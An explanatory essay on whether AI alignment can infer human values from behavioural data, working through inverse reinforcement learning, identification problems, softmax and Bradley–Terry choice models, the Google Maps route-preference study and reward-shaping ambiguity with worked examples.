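# Reverse engineering human values from billions of human examples: what it would take

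## What the claim says and what would have to be found

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Nobody has written down what people want in a form that a machine could follow, so some researchers hope to recover human values from humans themselves. Reverse engineering a device means working out what it does, and how, by examining finished specimens. People in the field sometimes say that we can reverse engineer human values because there are billions of humans to learn from. There are about eight billion people, and the records they have left behind are more numerous still.

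The claim conflates two proposals. The first starts from behavioural records, meaning any trace of what people did, chose, said or rated that someone uses as data. The second studies living people as examples of minds that already have values, to learn how they came to have them. The two proposals need different evidence, and "billions" refers to something different in each.

### Learning from the record of what people do

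Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the case for behavioural records in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He wants machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, which start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching people choose. The technique he builds on is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. His first reason for hope that this could work in practice is that there are "vast amounts of written and filmed information about humans doing things", and about other humans reacting. Film of a man pushing to the front of a queue, for example, shows his choice and also, in the faces behind him, what other people thought of it. Russell expects the technology for modelling human values from these records to arrive long before superintelligent machines do. He also expects companies to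 have a strong commercial incentive to develop it, since a single household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy the industry.

Russell then lists the difficulties. People are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how much they can compute, so their actions do not always reflect their values. A machine that assumed every chess move reflected the player's wishes would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. People also differ, so somebody has to settle conflicts between them, and some people are evil. Russell thinks robots can probably learn from non-rational behaviour only with the aid of "much better cognitive models of humans", that is, accounts of how people's wants lead to their actions, including their mistakes. For evil, he tentatively suggests a filter that comes from Kant's moral philosophy, not from the archive. It would reject any set of wants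 that gives no weight to other people's well-being, because if everyone had such wants, nobody would get much of what they wanted.

Russell's argument has two halves, and the slides for his talk *AI* put both on one page, with the vast evidence above and the human failings below. The data are plentiful but hard to interpret. Quoting only the first half overstates what Russell promised.

Some researchers are more optimistic about reading values from choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences (roughly, how much weight people give to what others get), concludes that one can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with error bars that reflect the real uncertainty. This conflicts with Russell less than it first appears to, because the study uses a statistical model of utility and the researchers supply the account of how a person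 turns utility into a choice. The paper describes its result as the simplest version of the idea and looks ahead to richer models of how people reason, which Russell said were missing.

### Learning from people as working examples

In July 2022 two alignment researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, argued that their colleagues were neglecting humans, the one available example of minds with values. For example, theorists working on how to specify a machine that wants to make diamonds, a goal they picked because it looked easy to define, had gone straight to abstract designs. But some people do care about diamonds, so there is a true causal story of how they came to care. A researcher who looks for that story knows it exists, but has no such assurance about a speculative design.

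Turner and Pope illustrate the point with an imagined alien whose civilisation solved alignment a while ago by training computers made of protein, which stand for humans. The alien has forgotten how this was done, and it cannot promise that the method works for smarter minds or different architectures. It has to leave, but it can hand over "a few billion of the trained protein computers" for inspection. Turner and Pope suggest that any sensible alignment researcher would make it a top priority to find out how the aliens had done it.

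They propose a programme of research into how values form, and do not claim that the volume of examples alone is enough. They allow that human minds may turn out too hard to understand in the ways that matter. They also say that humans provide huge amounts of evidence only when somebody interprets it properly, which they treat as the unsolved part. The guarantee that an explanation exists does not show how hard it will be to find. Atomic nuclei held their energy for a very long time before anyone could extract it. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) makes a similar argument, with the same limit. Human values exist and guide real actions, so they are proof that a generally intelligent agent can be aligned to some moral code to some degree. The post leaves as questions for further work what kind of thing a value is computationally and how a brain comes to hold one.

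*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* gives the clearest account of why humans supply billions of examples (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). In it, Pope counts each person as a separate data point on how training produces values, because each has a slightly different way of learning, slightly different reward circuitry in the brain and a different upbringing. Human evolution, which other writers had used as their main evidence on the same question, happened once. Pope put roughly 60 per cent of his weight on evidence from human learning and 4 per cent on evolution, and spread the rest over other sources such as economics and machine learning. He conceded that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, and in a later note he moved much of the weight to results in machine learning.

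The claim is that billions of cases are more informative than one, which is weaker than saying that billions are enough. A living person counts as an observation only once somebody has measured what they experienced, what they found rewarding and what they came to care about afterwards. A supermarket's sales ledger, for example, would be very useful to someone working from behavioural records but almost useless to someone asking how values form.

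On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave another reason to look for the process that produced human values. A photograph of an old painting will match it better than a hand-painted copy on everything the camera records, but the copy will also have brush texture and the smell of paint, which nobody thought to measure. Similarly, if human values have aspects that nobody has listed, repeating the process that produced them might reproduce those aspects too. This is a good argument for wanting to know the process, but it helps less with finding it, because the analogy assumes a copyist who already knows how to paint.

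### Four things one might recover

Neither proposal specifies what the finished product would be. Writers on alignment are often vague about this. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the literature rarely distinguishes explicitly between values and preferences, and it also mixes in desires and intentions. To judge the claim about billions of humans, it helps to distinguish four things: a predictor of behaviour, a reward function, the process that forms values, and the values a person would endorse on reflection. A small act shows how much they differ. On her way to work with a colleague, Anna passes a man begging outside the station and drops two euros in his cup.

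A **predictor of behaviour** estimates the chance that Anna will give again tomorrow. It might use the weather, the day of the week and whether she has change on her, without modelling why she gives. It can be very accurate as long as tomorrow resembles the mornings it learned from. Suppose the shops round the station stop taking cash and Anna stops carrying coins. She might buy the man a sandwich instead, or she might give nothing and feel relieved. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the methods of economists and computer scientists, notes that systems that imitate behaviour can fail to predict how people adapt to a new environment.

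A **reward function** is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. Suppose Anna puts +5 on the man getting something to eat, −2 on parting with two euros and −4 on her colleague seeing her walk past. Giving then scores 3 and walking past scores −4, so she gives. If the colleague is away, walking past scores 0, and she still gives. Now suppose the first number is zero, so that she doesn't care whether the man eats. She still gives when the colleague is there, because −2 is higher than −4, but when she is alone she keeps her money, because walking past scores 0. Reward functions are attractive because they can be used to predict what someone will do in new situations, but they do this well only if they are the right ones. According to the same 2026 paper, a wrongly identified model of someone's wants may predict no better in new conditions than plain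 imitation.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how Anna came to have them. Perhaps her grandmother always stopped for people asking for money, or perhaps Anna was once short of money for a whole winter, and something in her brain turned the experience into a lasting concern for people in that position. Turner and Pope want to understand this **process that forms values**. Two people with identical numbers today may have acquired them in different ways, and their numbers may diverge once they move to a city where nobody gives. Someone who hoped to produce a similar concern in a machine would want to know how it formed in Anna.

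On the train Anna thinks it over. She may decide that she gave because of her colleague, that she doesn't much like this about herself, and that in future she will send the money to a night shelter. Or she may decide that she was right to give the coin. The **values she would endorse on reflection** are the ones she still holds after this kind of thinking. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end of it. People come to regret things that pleased them at the time, and are sometimes glad later of things that were hard. The paper accepts that its definition depends on when the person is asked. Anna may judge her gift of two euros differently at thirty and at sixty, and film of her giving it will not show either judgement.

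It is easy to succeed at one of these and report success at another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the dominant methods for training language models make a similar mistake by treating data about people's preferences as an adequate representation of their values. More data would not fix that. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the epistemic problem of finding out what people want from the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, and adds a dynamic problem because the target changes. Behavioural records bear on the epistemic problem, but somebody has to decide the normative question of whether a machine should serve the wants Anna acted on at the station or the view she reached on the train.

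### From wants to acts

A little notation helps with what happens between Anna's wants and her hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into parts. The policy, π, is the full rule that says what she would do in each situation, including situations she will never meet. The reward function, R, says how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes inside it. Put the reward function into the planner and out comes the policy:

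p(R) = π

A behavioural record is a sample from the policy π, and a good predictor approximates π. Neither is the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the policy perfectly, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing from watching more. The observer must still divide the policy into a planner and a reward function. Anna may have given the man a coin because she wanted him to eat and planned sensibly. She may also have wanted to keep her money but given it away because she panics when people look at her.

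The planner and the reward function describe a person's behaviour from the outside. Russell remarks in a note that a human "knows" her reward function only in the sense that she acts as if she did. The cognitive mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour, and it may contain nothing like a table of numbers. Anna might weigh up costs and benefits, or the rattle of a cup might set off a habit she has had since she was six. You can ignore this difference if you only want to predict what she will do next Tuesday, but not if you want to learn how values form.

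### Estimating a quantity and identifying it

Whether billions of examples help depends on whether the problem is one of estimation or identification, a distinction economists have used since the 1940s. Estimating something means working out its value from a limited sample, and larger samples do this better. Something is identified if unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the idea to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed imagining that we have the complete probability distribution behind the observations and then asking what remains unknown. Manski writes that "more of the same kind of data" will not resolve what remains. Resolving it requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

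If a camera outside Anna's station records passers-by and one in ten gives, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 3 percentage points after 100 people, 0.3 points after 10,000, and less than a thousandth of a point after a billion. This is an estimation problem, so more data can make the answer as precise as anyone could want.

Some passers-by may give out of concern for the man, and others out of embarrassment at being seen to refuse. Let c and e be their shares of all passers-by, assuming for simplicity that nobody has any other motive. The camera shows only the sum, c + e = 10 per cent, so c could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. The footage rules out higher values, but even a billion passers-by would not narrow the range further. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that the data confine the answer to a range without determining it exactly.

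Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, gives a more everyday example. Someone who knows nothing about optics watches a person and a reflection move together. Innumerable observations of people in front of mirrors would not tell this observer whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something else causes both. Manski is just as strict about economists' claim that choices reveal preferences. Anna's choice to give the coin shows only that giving it was at least as good, to her, as anything else she could have done. It doesn't show how she ranks the sandwich against walking on.

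One could narrow the range for c by filming at five in the morning, when nobody else is around. Suppose that 4 per cent of passers-by give then. If concern for the man is as common at dawn as at rush hour, and if people feel embarrassed only when someone besides him is watching, then c is 4 per cent and e is 6 per cent. This different kind of footage is more informative than the footage of a billion passers-by, but the answer also depends on both assumptions, and neither can be checked from the footage. Under what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, an inference becomes less believable as its assumptions get stronger. Anyone who doubts that the early-morning crowd resembles the commuters is back to a range from 0 to 10 per cent.

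## How a reward function is inferred from choices

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It works well when someone can write the reward down. In chess, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and programs trained on that score by playing against themselves became better than any human player. Nobody knows how to write a similar score for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour.

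Russell and another computer scientist, Andrew Ng, introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 2000. They hoped it would help explain how people and animals learn, and also give machines goals. Economists had started earlier. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust trace the economists' work to Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of single choices. Rust extended these models to sequences of choices in 1987, under the name dynamic discrete choice.

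The economists mainly wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little record of how Danes behave under a lower one. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to infer their preferences, then computed what they would do under other rates. According to the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

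Both fields need a record of the situations people were in and what they did, a description of how each action leads to the next situation, and a model of choice that links people's wants to their actions. The inferred reward function depends on all three.

### From wants to odds

Suppose Marta drives to work and can take either a fast road or an old road through the villages. Over 100 days she takes the fast road 73 times. If she always took the road she wanted more, and always wanted the same one, the count would be 100 or zero. A model of choice therefore has to allow for some variation. The usual one is the softmax rule, in which U is how much she wants each option:

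P(fast) = exp(U_fast) / (exp(U_fast) + exp(U_old))

If she wants both roads equally, she takes each half the time. A difference of 1 in favour of the fast road makes her take it on 73% of days, a difference of 2 on 88%, and a difference of 3 on 95%. Running the rule backwards gives the inference:

U_fast − U_old = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

The full rule divides each U by a number σ, which measures how erratic Marta's choices are. Only the ratio can be inferred from her choices, so U has no natural unit. If she cared twice as much about the difference between the roads but was also twice as erratic, she would still take the fast road on 73 days. Analysts usually set σ to 1, which means U is measured in units of σ.

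Economists and computer scientists explain the noise differently. Economists assume that Marta always picks the road she wants more that day, but that the observer misses some of her reasons, such as a parcel to collect in one of the villages. If these hidden reasons vary according to a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the softmax rule follows exactly. Computer scientists more often assume that she chooses partly at random and gets a small bonus for being unpredictable. This is an odd account of human psychology, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about being unpredictable. But Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts assign the same probability to every record of behaviour, so no number of recorded trips would show which one is true of Marta.

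### What more days buy

The inferred difference of 1 is an estimate, and its standard error after n days is

1 / √(n × 0.73 × 0.27)

After 100 days the standard error is about 0.225, so the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.44. At the lower end Marta mildly prefers the fast road, and at the upper end she would take it four days out of five. After a million days the standard error is about 0.002 and the range runs from 0.990 to 0.999. Making the error 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many days. A million days is about 2,700 years, so in practice the data would have to come from many commuters.

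Strong preferences are harder to measure than weak ones. If Marta took the fast road on 99 days out of 100, the inferred difference would be 4.6 with a standard error of 1, because the estimate would rest on a single trip on the old road. It would take about 2,000 days to measure this preference as precisely as 100 days measured the weaker one. If she never took the old road, the formula would give an infinite difference, and we could conclude only that she wants the fast road a good deal more.

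All these ranges depend on the softmax rule being right. If Marta's choices follow some other rule, more days of data will narrow the ranges but won't correct the error from using the wrong rule.

### Several wants at once

Researchers usually describe each option by its features, such as travel time and tolls, and infer a weight for each feature. Unlike a single number for each road, these weights can be used to score roads Marta has never seen.

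Suppose the fast road saves Marta ten minutes and costs €2. A difference of 1 then means that ten minutes are worth 1 more to her than €2, which doesn't determine the value of either. If the toll rises to €3 and she starts taking the fast road on only half of her days, she is indifferent between the roads at that price, so ten minutes are worth €3 to her. The extra euro lowered the difference from 1 to 0, so a euro has a weight of 1 and a minute has a weight of 0.3. Marta therefore values her time at €18 an hour, and one can use these weights to predict her choices if a third road were available that takes five minutes longer and costs nothing.

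The €18 estimate was possible only because the toll changed; a longer record at the old toll could not have produced it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people travel, warn that such weights support a value of time only if nothing left out of the model changes along with the price. If the operator raised the toll in August, when Marta's office is quiet and she is in no hurry, the €18 would be wrong.

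With more features nobody solves the equations by hand. The reward becomes a weighted sum, θ · f, where f lists the features and θ their weights, and a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood. For the softmax rule, the direction in which to adjust the weights is simple:

gradient = observed feature totals − feature totals the model predicts

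In the simplest case, the only feature is whether Marta took the fast road. With a weight of 0, the model predicts that she takes it on 50 days out of 100. She took it on 73, so the gradient is +23 and the weight goes up. With a weight of 2, the model predicts 88 days, so the gradient is −15 and the weight goes down. The search stops near 1, where the prediction matches the 73 days observed.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula in 2008 by a different argument. Many rules would reproduce Marta's 73 fast days. She might take the old road on the last 27 days of the period, or whenever it rains. Ziebart's group proposed choosing the rule with maximum entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the observed totals. Here, that rule gives her a 73% chance of taking the fast road each day, whatever she did the day before. In the general case, this method gives the softmax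 rule, with the same weights as maximum likelihood.

This replaced Ng and Russell's approach, which was to find a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart objected that people's choices are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always leave out something people cared about. For example, no reward function can make both roads in Marta's record the clear winner.

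### When one choice leads to another

A real drive consists of many choices, and each turn affects which turns come next. Marta may join a slow queue because it leads to an empty motorway, and an observer who looked only at the queue would conclude that she likes queues. The model therefore needs the value of an action to include what it leads to. If r is the immediate reward, s the present situation, a the action and s′ the next situation, then (leaving out any discount for later rewards, and with σ set to 1):

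Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V is the value of being in a situation, given everything one could do from there. The last line is the softmax rule again, with Q in place of U. On a map where the result of every turn is certain, the rule gives each complete route a probability proportional to exp(total reward along the route).

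The computer starts with trial weights. It works backwards from the destination to find V and Q, then forwards from the start to find which roads a driver with those weights would use. It compares these with the roads that drivers did use, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. Each round requires solving the whole planning problem for the current weights, which is the main reason the method has been hard to scale. If six things about a situation matter and each can take ten values, there are a million situations to work through.

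### Comparing two things at a time

The people who train language models use the softmax rule in its smallest form, with two options and no later consequences. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, reads an answer and gives it a score r. The chance that the rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

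Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is Marta's equation applied to answers instead of roads, so if 73% of raters prefer A, its score should be about 1 higher than B's. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks more probable. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. That probability is 0.8 if the model gave the chosen answer a 20% chance, and 0.05 if it gave it 95%. Training this way takes much less computation than working from drives because it doesn't require solving a planning problem.

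The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change its predictions. The formula can also be tested. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each difference is about 1 point, so A should score about 2 points above C and about 88% of raters should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores will fit all three results, and collecting more comparisons of the same three answers will not help.

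### The Google Maps study

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) applied the full method to the world's roads, inferring drivers' route preferences from trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application.

The trips covered two weeks. The team removed users' identities, discarded trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, and split the rest by date to train on some days and test on others. It trained the model on 110 million routes. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long, took 13 minutes and crossed about 100 road segments. The model treats each of about 200 million road segments as a situation and each turn as an action. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface and type of road.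 The trained model gives every link in the network a score, and the app can add these up to find the best route to any destination.

The headline result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality. To measure quality, the team took trips it had held back from training and counted how often the model's best route was exactly the one that the person had driven. The comparison was with a system that starts from the fastest route and adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, Barnes and colleagues report:

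| How the route was chosen | Exact matches | Average overlap with the driven route |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Inferred reward function | 49.6% | 72.1% |

Exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points, which is 16% of the older system's 42.8%. The overlap rose by only 3 points, so many of the older system's misses must have been near misses. The 24% is for mopeds and scooters, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The team had no worldwide data for these and tested them only within a set of nine metropolitan areas. Both figures measure how much better the app became at predicting where people would drive, not whether people arrived sooner or liked their routes better. The app still missed the exact route about half the time.

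Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are individual corrections, one for each link in the road network, so the parameter count overstates how much detail the model gives about what drivers want. These corrections accounted for most of the improvement over the hand-tuned system. In the nine test areas, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of car trips. A neural network that used only general features of roads matched 46.3%, the corrections alone matched 49.3%, and the two together matched 50.3%.

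Some of these corrections have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave it a large bonus. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although posts blocked it, and the model gave it a large penalty. These corrections are useful in a navigation app, but anyone who read the reward function as a list of what people value would mistake map errors for preferences. Barnes and colleagues accept that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after careful data cleaning.

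The corrections also leave little data for each parameter, because there are hundreds of millions of parameters to estimate. If all 110 million routes were average car trips, they would contain about 11 billion crossings, or 30 for each parameter. With 30 days of data on Marta, the standard error would be about 0.4. Traffic concentrates on main roads, so many side streets would have far fewer than 30 crossings.

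### What made the scale possible

Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years, and it would have taken far longer without several simplifications. The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. It merged road segments that offered no choice of turn and restructured the busiest junctions. These two changes made training 2.7 times faster and had almost no effect on accuracy. The team used travel times predicted from past traffic instead of live conditions. Everybody in a region who used the same kind of vehicle shared one reward function, regardless of individual differences.

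The standard method assumes that a driver weighs every possible route to the destination. Barnes and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the driver weighs every option only for the next few turns, then follows the single best route. The version that looked ten steps ahead made the most accurate predictions and trained 70% faster than the standard method. The researchers suggest that drivers may think this way, considering nearby options in detail and the rest of the trip only roughly. But this version was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, which is weak evidence of how drivers think.

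### Why roads suit the method

Route choice meets almost all of the method's requirements. The map lists the available actions, and each turn leads to a known place. The trip ends within minutes, and a route can be scored by adding up the scores of its parts. Most helpfully, people type in where they want to go, so the model only has to infer how they trade off the ways of getting there. In most of life people don't state their goals, and inferring them is a large part of the problem.

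The measure of success was also favourable, because the team only had to predict the next trip on the same roads. Tran and colleagues find that travel research has much less evidence about how well learned rewards predict people's responses to real changes, such as a new toll. They also warn that a learned reward may reflect the influence of the platform people were using. Google's data came from people who were already getting directions from its app, so some of what looks like a preference for a road may be a habit of following those directions.

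Inferring a reward function is harder when a trip is part of a day's schedule. Tran and colleagues describe a parent who has to drop a child at school, get to work on time and perhaps buy groceries on the way home. After the city introduces a toll, the parent's recorded route goes around it. The parent may have wanted to save money, needed to meet the school deadline, had no access to a car that day, not known about another road, or been avoiding traffic caused by other drivers. A gap in the GPS signal may even have made it look like there was a detour when there wasn't one. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six explanations.

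## Why different wants and beliefs can produce the same choices

Some of the explanations for the parent's detour are about wants and others are about beliefs. This ambiguity would remain even if the data had no gaps and people made no errors. Suppose that people choose well, meaning that they follow the softmax rule and take account of where each action leads, and that an observer knows exactly how often they take each action in each situation. Many different reward functions would still fit those frequencies.

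*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example. Someone who moves from place A to place B may do so because she likes B or because she dislikes A.

### Two reasons for moving to a village

Erik lives in either a city or a village, and each year he can stay or move. Next year's rewards count 0.9 times as much to him as this year's, so his discount factor, β, is 0.9. Suppose that each year he starts in the village is worth 1 to him, each year he starts in the city is worth 0, and moving subtracts 0.5. He will move to the village as soon as he can and stay there. The table shows these rewards beside a very different set that leads to the same behaviour.

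| Situation and action | Erik likes living in the village | Erik likes setting off for the village |
|---|---|---|
| In the city, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In the city, move | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| In the village, stay | 1 | 0 |
| In the village, move | 0.5 | −9.5 |

In the right-hand column, Erik gets nothing from village life, but he gets a thrill from setting off for the village and would hate to leave it. If he takes the better option every year and we count all later years, moving out of the city beats staying there by 0.85 in both columns. Once he is in the village, staying beats moving by 1.85 in both.

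One can produce such alternatives at will with a formula called reward shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

As before, s′ is the situation that follows from taking action a in situation s. Φ is any function that gives each situation a number, and E means the average over the situations the action might lead to. The right-hand column uses a Φ of 10 for the village and 0 for the city. Setting off from the city therefore earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9, which turns −0.5 into 8.5. Staying in the village earns the same 9 but loses 10, which turns 1 into 0.

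The extra terms make no difference to Erik's choices because they cancel out over time. They add reward when he reaches a situation and subtract it a year later for being in it. Only the subtraction for his starting situation remains, and he can't change where he started. The terms also make no difference if he follows the softmax rule, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), and the rule uses only the differences between those values.

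The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, for softmax choosers, two reward functions can produce the same choices in the same environment only if they differ by a shaping term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the equivalent result for machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. An observer can pick any long-run value for each situation, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour.

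An observer could even set all these values to zero. The reward for each action is then just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Marta, the commuter who took the fast road on 73% of days, this gives −0.31 for the fast road and −1.31 for the old one. This trivial answer always fits the behaviour perfectly, as Rawat and Rust point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it shows only that Marta wants to do what she usually does.

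### When the village stops taking newcomers

Now suppose the village council turns away anyone who tries to move in, so if Erik set off, he would end up back in the city. If he likes living in the village, he should stay at home, because setting off lowers his reward by 0.5 and doesn't get him into the village. If he likes setting off, he should try again every year and gain a reward of 8.5 each time. The two reward functions fitted his old behaviour equally well, but they now imply opposite actions.

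They disagree because the right-hand column rewards Erik for setting off, whether or not he arrives. If he got the extra 9 only on arrival, he would lose 0.5 on each failed attempt and would stay at home. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) proved that adding rewards of this kind, which depend on how the situation actually changes, never changes which behaviour is best. Before the ban, everyone who set off arrived, so no record from those years, however long, could show whether Erik enjoyed setting off or arriving.

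### More unknowns than observations

Even in a small world with 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, a person's reward function has 30 numbers, one for each combination of situation and action. Her beliefs about where each action leads add 270 more, because each combination has 10 possible next situations, and the probabilities of nine determine the tenth. Her discount factor brings the total to 301 unknowns.

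Her behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, two for each situation. An observer can measure how often she takes each of the three actions in a situation, but the third frequency follows from the other two. A longer record makes the estimates of these frequencies more precise but does not provide any more independent numbers.

Even an observer who knew her beliefs and discount factor would have to infer 30 rewards from 20 frequencies. The 10 numbers that the frequencies leave undetermined are the values of Φ, one for each situation.

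### Beliefs that look like wants

Marta's choices show that the fast road is worth 1 more to her than the old one. Suppose there is no toll and the roads differ only in travel time. If she thinks the fast road saves her ten minutes, she values each minute saved at 0.1. If she thinks it saves five minutes, she values each at 0.2. We can infer only the product of these two numbers from her choices, so any pair that multiplies to 1 fits them equally well.

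How she responds to new information depends on what she already believed. Suppose a new sign tells her, correctly, that the fast road saves ten minutes. If she already believed this, she will keep taking it on 73% of days. If she had believed it saved five, the road's advantage doubles to 2 and she will take it on 88% of days. The estimate that she values her time at €18 an hour also depends on her beliefs, because it assumes she knew the road saved ten minutes. If she believed it saved five, the same choices imply €36 an hour.

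If we confuse someone's beliefs with their wants, we can misjudge their character. A man who never gives to a charity may not care about the people it is meant to help, or he may think the money never reaches them. An audit showing that the money does reach them would change his behaviour only in the second case.

If researchers know what people want, they can instead infer what people believe from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and made some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs. They could then infer from where players chose to serve how players thought serve location affected their chances of winning.

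Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real odds. A researcher could then infer what Marta believes about her commute by timing the roads. The assumption is strong, since Marta may never have timed the old road, and it is even stronger for choices people make only once or twice in their lives, such as whom to marry.

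### What narrows the answer

One way to choose among the remaining reward functions is to fix some of the rewards in advance. If we know the reward for one action in each situation, along with people's beliefs and discount factor, their choices determine all the other rewards. In Rust's original study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of readers who pay for serialised fiction used the option to stop reading, and assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story.

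Researchers disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation and says it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Erik's case shows how both can be right. Suppose an analyst assumes that staying put is worth 0 everywhere. Only the reward function in the right-hand column then fits Erik's behaviour. If he actually likes village life, the analyst will match all his past choices but wrongly predict that he keeps setting off after the ban. Some reward function that satisfies the assumption will always fit Erik's old behaviour, so no amount of data on that behaviour could reveal the mistake.

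Another option is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards that rarely change over time, or that depend on only a few features. Other researchers assume that rewards depend only on the situation, not the action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A reward function learned with this restriction let the robot develop a new crawling gait, while a method that imitated the original behaviour failed completely. But Kang shows that the method's mathematical guarantee also requires actions to have predictable consequences, situations to be suitably linked and training to end exactly at its optimum, and that the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions is not met.

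The most informative option is to watch the same person in a different environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can choose the environments, much as a psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze. They separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. They treat sets of rewards as equivalent if they differ only in scale or by a constant added to every reward. If the experimenter can set up any environment, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, removes all other ambiguity except the possibility that the person wants nothing. That possibility remains because they assume people always take a best action, and all actions are equally good to someone who is totally indifferent, so any behaviour is compatible with indifference.

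Cao and colleagues show that, for softmax choosers, two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Erik's world before and after the ban meets this condition. If he stops setting off, he was not doing it for the thrill. A few years of behaviour after the ban would reveal more about this than a lifetime before it. But two environments are not enough if the same change to the reward counts as shaping in both, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

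A change in patience can have the same effect as a change in the environment. If next year counted only 0.3 times as much to Erik, village life would no longer be worth moving for, but he would still set off if he enjoyed doing so. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two or three people who differ in their environments or discount factors reveal a reward function they share.

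These results all assume that the reward function stays the same while the environment or the person's patience changes. Nobody can adjust Erik's patience, so in practice an analyst would have to compare him with a less patient man and assume that both want the same things. The results also assume that people know how the new environment works. If Erik keeps setting off for a year after the ban, he may not have heard about it.

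### Whether the ambiguity matters

Reward functions that differ only by shaping predict the same behaviour, so someone building a navigation app might not care which one they use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) says more generally that whether ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Researchers could reasonably ignore the ambiguity for much of the field's history because, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes, most earlier work aimed only to mimic good behaviour in the environments where the data came from.

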